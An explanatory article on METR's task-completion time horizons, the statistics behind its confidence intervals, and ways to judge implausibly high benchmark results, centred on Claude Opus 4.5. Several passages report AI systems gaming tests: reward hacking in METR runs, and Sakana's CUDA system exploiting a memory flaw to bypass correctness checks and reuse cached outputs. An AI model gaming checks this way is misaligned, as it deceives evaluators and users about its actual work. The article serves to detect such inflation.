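# Judging implausibly high AI benchmark results by unpublished tasks and hands-on use

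## How benchmarks and time horizons measure a model

An AI capability evaluation runs a model through a set of tasks and converts the results into a number that measures what the model can do. Sometimes that number, or the upper end of its error range, is higher than people who know the model find believable. Evaluators then weigh it against other evidence, such as the model's performance on tasks that didn't count toward the result and their own experience using it. METR, a non-profit that independently evaluates AI models, did this publicly for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

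A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The task suite is the set of tasks an evaluator uses to compute its reported result. In a simple benchmark, each task is a question with a known answer, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. METR's tasks are longer. The model receives written instructions, such as to train a classifier, and a computer to work on. It takes many steps and submits a result, which an automated function marks as a pass or a fail. Models behave partly at random, so a result based on one attempt per task would depend heavily on chance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where METR keeps its running results, describes six independent runs per task as the practice, while a March 2026 METR research note gives eight as the typical number.

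A language model cannot do much with such a task on its own. Evaluators have to write prompts for it, connect it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it, and limit how much text it may produce. They call this work elicitation, and doing it badly lowers a score for reasons unrelated to ability. METR staff first pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then start roughly 1,000 runs on a separate test set. Reviewers then check for reward hacking, which means getting a task scored as passed without doing it as intended, and re-score the runs where they find it. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

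The result comes with a confidence interval, the range of values that a stated statistical method gives for the estimate, usually at the 95% level. Its width depends heavily on whether the suite still contains tasks the model fails. A suite is saturated when it has too few hard tasks left to tell strong models apart. Two models that both solve nearly every task then get nearly the same score, however much their abilities differ.

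### Off-suite tasks, unpublished tasks and hands-on use

An off-suite task is one that an evaluator gives to a model without counting the outcome towards the reported result. An unpublished task is one whose text and solution have never been public. A task can be either without being the other. Most of METR's suite is unpublished, since METR lists public statements and solutions for only 34 of its 228 tasks (about 15%), but every task in the suite counts towards the result. A famous programming puzzle that an evaluator gives a model out of curiosity is off-suite, but its solution may be widely available online.

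Keeping a task unpublished protects against contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Using tasks from outside the benchmark suite helps with a different problem, that the suite's tasks may happen to suit the model. The research group Epoch AI went outside the suite when it gave six models real work from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

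Hands-on use is unscored interaction with a model, from which the user forms an impression of what it can do. For example, a programmer might use a model for a week and conclude that it loses track of what it is doing in large projects. This conclusion is informative, but without a scoring rule there is no pass rate, and there is usually no record of how many attempts the conclusion is based on.

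### The 50% time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% means little to anyone who does not know the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a unit that outsiders can picture, the time a human needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts a 50% success rate.

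To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete them while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to a review of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, participants earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Successful attempts of one hour and four hours therefore give a task length of two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that this procedure gave no usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR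 used an expert's value instead.

Next the model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon by construction. The formula is easier to read as odds:

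p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

With a slope of 1, a task half as long as the horizon has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A task a quarter as long has odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. For any other slope, the 80% horizon follows from setting the odds to 4 and solving for t:

(h/t)^β = 4, therefore t = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

The smaller β is, the flatter the curve, and the further the 80% horizon drops below the 50% one. Take three imaginary models that all have a 50% horizon of four hours:

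| Slope β | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Task length at which success falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 0.5 | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 64 hours |

The models have the same headline figure, but the last would be far worse than the first for anyone who needs a job done reliably. Its curve also predicts one success in five on 64-hour tasks, though METR's suite has no tasks that long. The curves of real models are towards the flat end of the range. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.6.

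METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the pair under which the observed passes and failures are most likely. The tasks come in about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without this weighting, a model that happened to be good at that family's type of problem would get credit for it 16 times.

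METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again to the resulting data set. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values of h form the interval. The interval often extends a factor of two in both directions and mainly reflects how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. The method treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

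Time horizons are often misread. The figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, given in the introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the project, and somebody who knows the code would often be much quicker.

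Equal steps in human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to determine how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear (on a logarithmic scale) elsewhere. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

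A time horizon is formally defined by a model's average success on tasks of a given length drawn from a particular distribution, so the same model can have a different horizon on a different distribution. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate machine-learning benchmark and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Both figures could be correct, and anyone who finds one too high should first check which tasks it was measured on.

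### METR's suite and its revision in January 2026

The current version of the original suite has 228 tasks from three sources. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 come from SWAA, a set of short software tasks that METR wrote for the suite, some of which take a person about a second. The remaining five are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, in which the model has to optimise something, such as a program's speed. All the tasks are self-contained and have a clear criterion of success, unlike most paid work.

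Until January 2026 the suite had 170 tasks. In the revision described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the removed and changed tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to reward-hack. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, its in-house software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move had a small effect overall, but in a comparison of five models on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, so their scores had partly reflected elicitation.

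METR's estimates for the same models shifted under the new task suite, some of them considerably. GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new task mix and random noise in the runs, and notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

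The revision was meant mainly to improve measurement of long tasks, and it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite. The other 26 lengths are estimates.

### Why the top of the range is the least certain part

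Measuring a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, requires both shorter tasks that the model mostly solves and longer tasks that it mostly fails. METR has plenty of both for a model with a one-hour horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, it has hundreds of attempts at shorter tasks but very few at longer ones, because only a few of its tasks are that long and none exceeds 30 hours.

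Because the suite has so few long tasks, the bootstrap produces a lopsided interval. Some of the random redraws leave out the few long tasks that the model failed. Without those failures, the fitted curve stays high for long tasks and crosses the 50% line far beyond the longest task in the suite. Other redraws include those failures twice, but the estimate cannot fall very far because the model solved many shorter tasks. The data therefore constrain the lower bound, while the upper bound can depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

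Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is over twice the length of any task the model attempted. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. She gave more weight to the model's results on 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which it solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. These counts don't require fitting a curve, but they still rely on someone's guess that the tasks are longer than eight hours.

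Those guesses are hard to replace with measurements. Paying several experts to spend days on one task is expensive, and a study that stops people after eight hours cannot time a task that takes twenty. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

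Longer tasks would help, but Cotra doubts that time horizons are still a meaningful measure at that scale. Five people cannot usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month of software work divides fairly well into pieces that different people can do in parallel. If long projects generally split this way, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. A 500-hour horizon would then provide little more information than a 100-hour one.

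*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November 2026. The updated suite contains tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week. The human completion times in the suite are again mostly estimates.

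## The Claude Opus 4.5 estimate and the argument against its upper bound

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its time-horizon chart on December 19, 2025, less than a month after Anthropic released the model. Still using the original suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the highest it had published, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

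METR warned in the announcement that the suite had too few long tasks to put a confident upper limit on the model's horizon. It said it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon above 20 hours. It based this on its experience of interacting with the model, the model's performance on specific tasks (some from outside the suite), and the model's benchmark performance.

METR doubted the upper bound but did not suggest that the central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was too high. A month later, in a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stood by the whole interval ("we mean those error bars"), and the note's author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. This is consistent with the December warning about the upper bound, because the interval reflects only the suite's results, while METR's opinion of the model also reflected what its staff had learned elsewhere.

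The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model that METR had measured a month earlier. METR attributed the wide gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons to a flatter success curve, since the model did comparatively well on long tasks. METR points out that extra successes on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon because the fitted curve has only two parameters, so the lower figure doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was worse at half-hour tasks. The flatness matters for the argument about the upper bound because, on a flat curve, a much longer horizon only modestly raises the success rate on any given task.

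### The reasoning behind the doubt

METR stated its conclusion and its kinds of evidence without spelling out how it got from one to the other. The argument presumably goes like this:

1. A model with a 20-hour horizon would do visibly better than a model with a five-hour horizon, both on other tasks and in ordinary use.
2. METR's staff did not see Opus 4.5 perform that well.
3. They had tested and used it enough that they would have seen it.
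4. So the high upper bound reflects the shortage of long tasks in the suite, not the model's ability.

METR's conclusion was quite weak, so it needed little support from informal evidence. Only 2.5% of the bootstrap redraws gave a horizon above the upper bound. Anyone who treated that as a rough probability would already have been surprised by a true horizon of more than 20 hours, even without using the model. If METR had said that it would be surprised by anything above eight hours, it would have had to rely much more on its impressions.

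The upper bound was also doubtful for a reason METR did not list. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the original suite, so a horizon of 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 would have been a sevenfold jump. At the doubling time METR measured on that suite for models since 2023 (165 days), the best models would need about 15 months to improve that much, but these two came out within weeks of each other. Such a jump is possible, but the upper end of a wide interval is not enough evidence to make it likely.

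### How different a 20-hour model would look

The claim that a 20-hour model would look visibly different can be put in numbers. The two published horizons determine the slope of the fitted curve. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, so:

(289/27)^β = 4, therefore β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

Now take two imaginary models with this slope, one with a horizon of 20.4 hours (METR's upper bound) and one with a horizon of 4.8 hours (its central estimate), and give both a task that takes a person five hours:

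odds for the 20.4-hour model: (20.4/5)^0.585 ≈ 2.28, or a 70% chance of success

odds for the 4.8-hour model: (4.8/5)^0.585 ≈ 0.98, or a 49% chance

The horizons differ by a factor of more than four, but the success rates differ by only about 20 percentage points. To tell such rates apart, an evaluator needs enough tasks that luck is an unlikely explanation. Under the usual standard (a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number is

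n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the success rate of the 4.8-hour model and p₁ that of the 20.4-hour model. For five-hour tasks this comes to about 47. Other task lengths give the following:

| Task length | 20.4-hour model succeeds | 4.8-hour model succeeds | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 85% | about 130 |
| 1 hour | 85% | 71% | about 73 |
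| 5 hours | 70% | 49% | about 47 |
| 10 hours | 60% | 39% | about 44 |

The tasks have to be independent. Six attempts at each of eight tasks give 48 runs but much less information than 48 different tasks would, because a model often passes or fails the same task every time. The evaluator also has to know that the tasks take five hours. METR typically times four people on each task in its suite, and doing that for 47 five-hour tasks would take 940 hours of expert work.

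METR did not say how many off-suite tasks it had tried. Suppose there were six, each about five hours long, and Opus 4.5 solved three. A model with a 20.4-hour time horizon would solve three or fewer about a quarter of the time. A model with a 4.8-hour horizon is less than twice as likely as that model to solve exactly three, so the result would support METR's view only slightly, lowering a 2.5% chance of a 20-hour horizon to about 1.5%.

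A 20.4-hour horizon is even harder to tell from a 4.8-hour one through a few days of ordinary use, because most requests are short. Someone who gives the model 40 fifteen-minute tasks in a week should expect about three failures if its horizon is 20.4 hours and six if it is 4.8. Few people would notice the difference without keeping a tally. Users can also see things like whether the model lost track of its plan, which might distinguish the two cases faster than counting failures. But nobody has worked out how often a model with a 20-hour horizon loses track of its plan, so it's hard to say how much faster.

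### What a different slope would change

All of this depends on the slope. A steeper curve makes the two models much easier to tell apart on five-hour tasks:

| Slope β | 20.4-hour model succeeds | 4.8-hour model succeeds | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.585 (Opus 4.5) | 70% | 49% | about 47 |
| 0.82 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 76% | 49% | about 25 |
| 1 | 80% | 49% | about 18 |
| 2 | 94% | 48% | about 7 |

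With a slope of 2, a handful of long tasks would nearly settle the matter, so METR's argument would be strong. The real slope for Opus 4.5 may have been steeper than the fitted one, because METR fits each model's slope separately on limited data, and an unusually flat curve may be partly noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared this method with one that gives all models the same slope. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. If Opus 4.5's flatness was mostly noise, METR's staff needed fewer tasks than the first table suggests, but still more than a handful unless the curve was far steeper than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

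The calculation could also err in the other direction, because it moves the whole curve to the right, making the 20.4-hour model better at everything, including half-hour tasks. The suite has many short tasks, so there is little doubt about that part of the curve. The uncertainty is in how fast success falls off on long tasks. A more realistic 20-hour model would therefore keep the 80% horizon at 27 minutes and have a flatter curve, with a slope of about 0.36. It would solve 63% of five-hour tasks instead of 70%, and telling it from the 4.8-hour model would take about 113 tasks. In ordinary use on short jobs, the two models would look almost the same.

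So the claim that METR's staff would have noticed is the weakest step in the argument. They may well have had more evidence than they described, and it would have been informative if the model had failed every long task they tried. But readers can't check this, because the published statement doesn't give the number of tasks, their lengths or the pass rate.

The claim also assumes that the other tasks resemble the suite. According to METR, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A model with a 20-hour horizon on METR's suite could fail at a ten-minute job in a graphical program, and that failure would be very weak evidence about the suite. Off-suite tasks are useful only if they are self-contained software or research problems like METR's, and long enough for the difference to show.

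### Whether the evidence was new

Other evidence can add to a suite's result only if it comes from outside the suite, and METR's wording leaves unclear how much of its evidence did. METR mentioned specific tasks "including some not in our time horizon suite", so the others were presumably in it. It also did not say whether "benchmark performance" meant other benchmarks, its own suite or both.

The interval already reflects results from the suite, so citing them again as a reason to lower the upper bound counts them twice. For example, one reader of METR's charts noted that Opus 4.5 had solved none of the tasks between 16 and 32 hours, where the fitted curve predicted that it would solve about a quarter. Those failures are a good reason to doubt a 20-hour horizon, but they were part of the data that produced the upper bound of 20 hours 25 minutes. Information that scoring discards would not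 be counted twice. For instance, METR's staff might read the transcripts and find that the model had been nowhere near a solution.

Other benchmarks have less of this problem, but an estimate meant to rely on them can easily include results from METR's suite. Another reader tried to infer the horizon from the model's other results. The reader assumed that Anthropic's Opus models improve at the same rate as its smaller Sonnet models, and calculated how far ahead of schedule Opus 4.5 was on five measures. It was about 1.3 months ahead on Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores and roughly on schedule on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but 4.5 months ahead on METR's 50% horizon. The reader concluded that the true horizon was probably between 190 and 210 minutes. However, the other two measures, METR's 80% horizon and the model's average success on METR's tasks, came from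 the same runs as the figure in question. Only Epoch's index and SWE-bench came from outside METR's suite, and they implied a somewhat lower central estimate, which METR had not disputed.

Even a fully separate benchmark would help less than it seems to, because SWE-bench problems are mostly short. Like METR's suite, a set of short tasks can confirm that a model is good at one-hour jobs but can't show how well it does on 20-hour ones.

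### What the January revision showed

The last step of the argument is that the upper bound was high because METR had too few long tasks. If so, adding long tasks should lower the upper bound towards the central estimate. If Opus 4.5 really had a 20-hour horizon, adding them should raise the estimate instead.

METR's revision of January 2026, which more than doubled the number of long tasks, came close to being such a test. METR gives these figures for Opus 4.5:

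| Suite | Central estimate | 95% interval | Upper bound divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (170 tasks) | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 4.4 |
| Revised (228 tasks) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |

(The original upper bound is slightly higher here than in the December announcement, 21 hours instead of 20.4.)

The upper bound fell to about 12 hours, which put a 20-hour horizon well outside the interval. The new tasks lowered it, as METR's explanation implied they would. METR had also moved to new software, but when it ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with that software, the upper bound was still 1,258 minutes (about 21 hours).

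The central estimate rose by 11%. The reader who had expected 190 to 210 minutes had therefore corrected it in the wrong direction, at least by this measure, although both figures are inside the new interval. METR left the central estimate alone, which turned out better than lowering it would have.

The revision was not a fully independent check, because METR kept 155 of the old tasks, which made up about two thirds of the new suite. The accuracy of the new bound also depends on METR's estimates of how long people need for the long tasks, most of which it had not timed. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true times were longer by that factor, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 would be about 28 hours, and a 20-hour horizon would be possible again.

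A milder correction would not restore it. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, which would put the upper bound between 15.5 and 18 hours. There may also be an error in the opposite direction, since METR times newcomers and thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need.

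### How METR worded later results

The larger suite was soon too easy as well. In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, and called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had questioned only the top of the interval for Opus 4.5, but this warning covered the whole measurement. That made sense, because the central estimate was itself in the range where the suite had few tasks.

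The estimate changed within two weeks. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction cut the central estimate by about a sixth, to the 12 hours that Cotra cited two days later, and the upper bound by a third, from 98 hours to 66. Both drops would be expected if the penalty had been too strong, because too much regularization flattens the curve, and for a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Since correcting a fitting error moved the upper bound by 32 hours, that bound depends mostly on how the curve is fitted.

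Evidence from outside the suite also began to suggest longer horizons. Cotra mentions AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. She thought agents might already have a horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications. In January, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, her median forecast for the best model's horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. This does not mean that METR was wrong about Opus 4.5, but it shows that informal evidence can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

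In May 2026, METR worded its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview differently, reporting a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Taken literally, this is contradictory, because the interval includes values below 16 hours. The 16 hours is better understood as the point at which METR no longer trusted its task suite, the same limit given in the notice on its chart.

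| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval | METR's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | Would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | Extremely noisy |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |

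The advantage of a fixed limit over the December statement is that readers don't have to trust METR's impression of a particular model. If METR had applied the 16-hour limit to Opus 4.5, it would have reached much the same verdict. Readers could have accepted the central estimate of 4.8 hours, which is far below the limit, and disregarded the upper bound of 20.4 hours, which is above it. The drawback is that a fixed limit doesn't show how far above 16 hours a model might be. METR's staff may have had a good idea of that from using Mythos Preview, but readers can't learn it from the words "at least".

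### The November 2026 suite

METR needed longer tasks to get past that limit. Many of the tasks in the new evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026 are also more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, a Newsroom America report (2026) on coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that test judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

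This brings some hands-on impressions into the measurement. METR's staff still use their own opinion to decide whether an evaluation design is useful, but they now apply it to a defined task, and their verdict counts towards the result. If a model seems to lack judgement, that can show up as a failed task instead of a sentence in an announcement.

The results also allow a rough check on the December judgement. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the task length the best models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, about five hours in late 2025 would become roughly 50 hours by late 2026, and 20 hours would become 200, or five working weeks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra reportedly manage tasks of about one week, which fits the five-hour starting point much better. But Opus 4.5 could have been far ahead of the trend, with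 later models improving on it more slowly than average, and the new suite uses a different mix of tasks.

A result for Opus 4.5 itself on tasks this long would be better evidence than a trend through other models, but METR would need many such tasks. At a slope of 0.585, a model with a 20.4-hour time horizon would solve about 40% of 40-hour tasks, and one with a 4.8-hour horizon would solve about 22%. Telling the two apart would take about 48 independent tasks, almost the same number as with five-hour tasks.

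## When a result counts as implausibly high

A result is implausibly high when it conflicts with what the evaluator had reason to expect. How much the conflict matters depends on the basis for the expectation. A physical or logical limit is the strongest reason for doubt, because no model can exceed it. The model's scores on related benchmarks are a weaker reason, and the trend across past models is weaker still. The evaluator's impression is usually the weakest.

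### Physical and logical limits

Limits are easiest to calculate for tests of speed. In several benchmarks, a model writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The score is the speed-up, which is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's kernel. The reference is usually written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

A processor can only do so many operations and move so much data per second, so every computation has a minimum time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works it out for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100:

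arithmetic: 2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations, at 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

data: 3 matrices × 4096² × 2 bytes ≈ 100 megabytes, at 3.35 terabytes per second ≈ 0.03 milliseconds

The processor can do both at once, so the minimum time is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter time means the timing is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel that does the whole multiplication can be more than 1.45 times as fast as PyTorch.

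A score is also implausibly high if it exceeds what the benchmark logically allows. METR points out that the highest legitimate score on a benchmark with a few broken tasks could be 98%. A model that scored 100% on it must have passed some tasks without solving them as intended.

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced its "AI CUDA Engineer", which uses language models to turn PyTorch code into kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

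A hundredfold speed-up over PyTorch is physically possible when the reference program does a lot of needless work, as it sometimes does. It isn't possible for a well-tuned operation like ordinary matrix multiplication, which PyTorch already runs at more than 1% of the hardware's limit. One of Sakana's largest reported gains, about 57-fold, was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Multiplying it out in full takes 2N³ operations, while scaling each row of the other matrix takes N², which is 8,192 times fewer when N is 4,096. Large ratios also occur in tests where nobody finds them absurd. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) cites an Anthropic kernel task on which Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speed-up and Claude Mythos Preview a 399-fold one.

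The size of Sakana's speed-ups was a reason to check them, and outsiders did. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a gain, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug in the code and said that getting wildly different results from two benchmark runs should have made Sakana stop and think. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. KernelBench v0.1 describes one way this can happen. If the evaluation reads the kernel's output from the same memory that holds the reference answer, a kernel that does nothing will pass.

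Sakana apologised, and its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gains looked closer to 10% to 100% (Techmeme, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*). The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came out that September. It reported that a new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times once the tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded. About three quarters of the apparent gain had disappeared, even though an average of 3.13 would have alarmed few people.

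Later work on kernels found the same pattern. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), a detector for physically impossible speeds rarely fired on its own. A hardware limit can prove that a result is wrong, but most wrong results stay below it. The full set of checks removed between 7 and 314 attempts per version of the agent. Some of these attempts gamed the test, while others only called PyTorch's own routines. Without the checks, average speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

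Some results that look impossible still include a real gain. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened their test by running it on the same inputs each time. One model's kernel scored a 5,309-fold speed-up because it stored its answer and reused it. On new inputs, it was still 20 times faster than the reference.

### Scores on related benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no physical limit to compare with, but a model that takes one benchmark has usually taken others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its usual form, the expected score is

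expected score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. The fitting procedure estimates all of these together from the published scores. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one, and a large positive residual means that the model did much better on this benchmark than its other results suggest.

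On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score σ(1), or 73%. If it scores 90%, the residual is 17 percentage points. A model would normally need a capability of 172 to score that high, 12 points above this model's index. For comparison, Epoch AI gives a score of 150.0 for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. The hypothetical model's result on this one benchmark would therefore be about ten months ahead of what its index predicts.

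The index is also uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, roughly three points either side of its score. An error of three index points would put the expected score in the example anywhere from 67% to 79%, so a residual of 17 percentage points would still stand out, but one of 5 would not. The evaluator should also leave the suspect benchmark out when calculating the index, because an inflated score would raise the expectation used to judge it.

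An index can predict time horizons too. Donahue took 19 models that had both a METR horizon and an index score, which he calculated mainly from the labs' own reported results, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon. On the 14 most recent models, the predictions amount to a doubling of the horizon for about every 11 index points:

expected horizon ≈ 9 hours × 2^((C − 177)/11)

The line gives an expected horizon of about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, which has an index score of 177, and METR measured 12 hours. For both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the line gives about 5 hours, and METR measured 4.9 and 3.7 hours respectively. Measured horizons that differ from the expected ones by a quarter to a third are therefore not unusual.

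This supports METR's doubt about Opus 4.5 better than the staff's impressions did. A horizon of 20.4 hours would have been four times the expected value, equivalent to a gain of 22 index points that appeared only on METR's tasks. The argument is slightly circular because Opus 4.5 was one of the models in the fit, but the models closest to it on the index had horizons of 3.7 and 5.9 hours, both far below 20.4.

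On April 7, 2026, a month before METR's result appeared, Donahue published a prediction that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 16 hours. METR had tested an early version in March, according to The Decoder. METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours seems to fit the prediction, but 16 hours is also the limit of what its suite can measure, so a model with a much longer horizon might have got the same result. The prediction also depended on the shape of the fitted curve. With all 19 models, a straight line gave 15.9 hours, a quadratic curve 27.1 and a cubic one 7.7.

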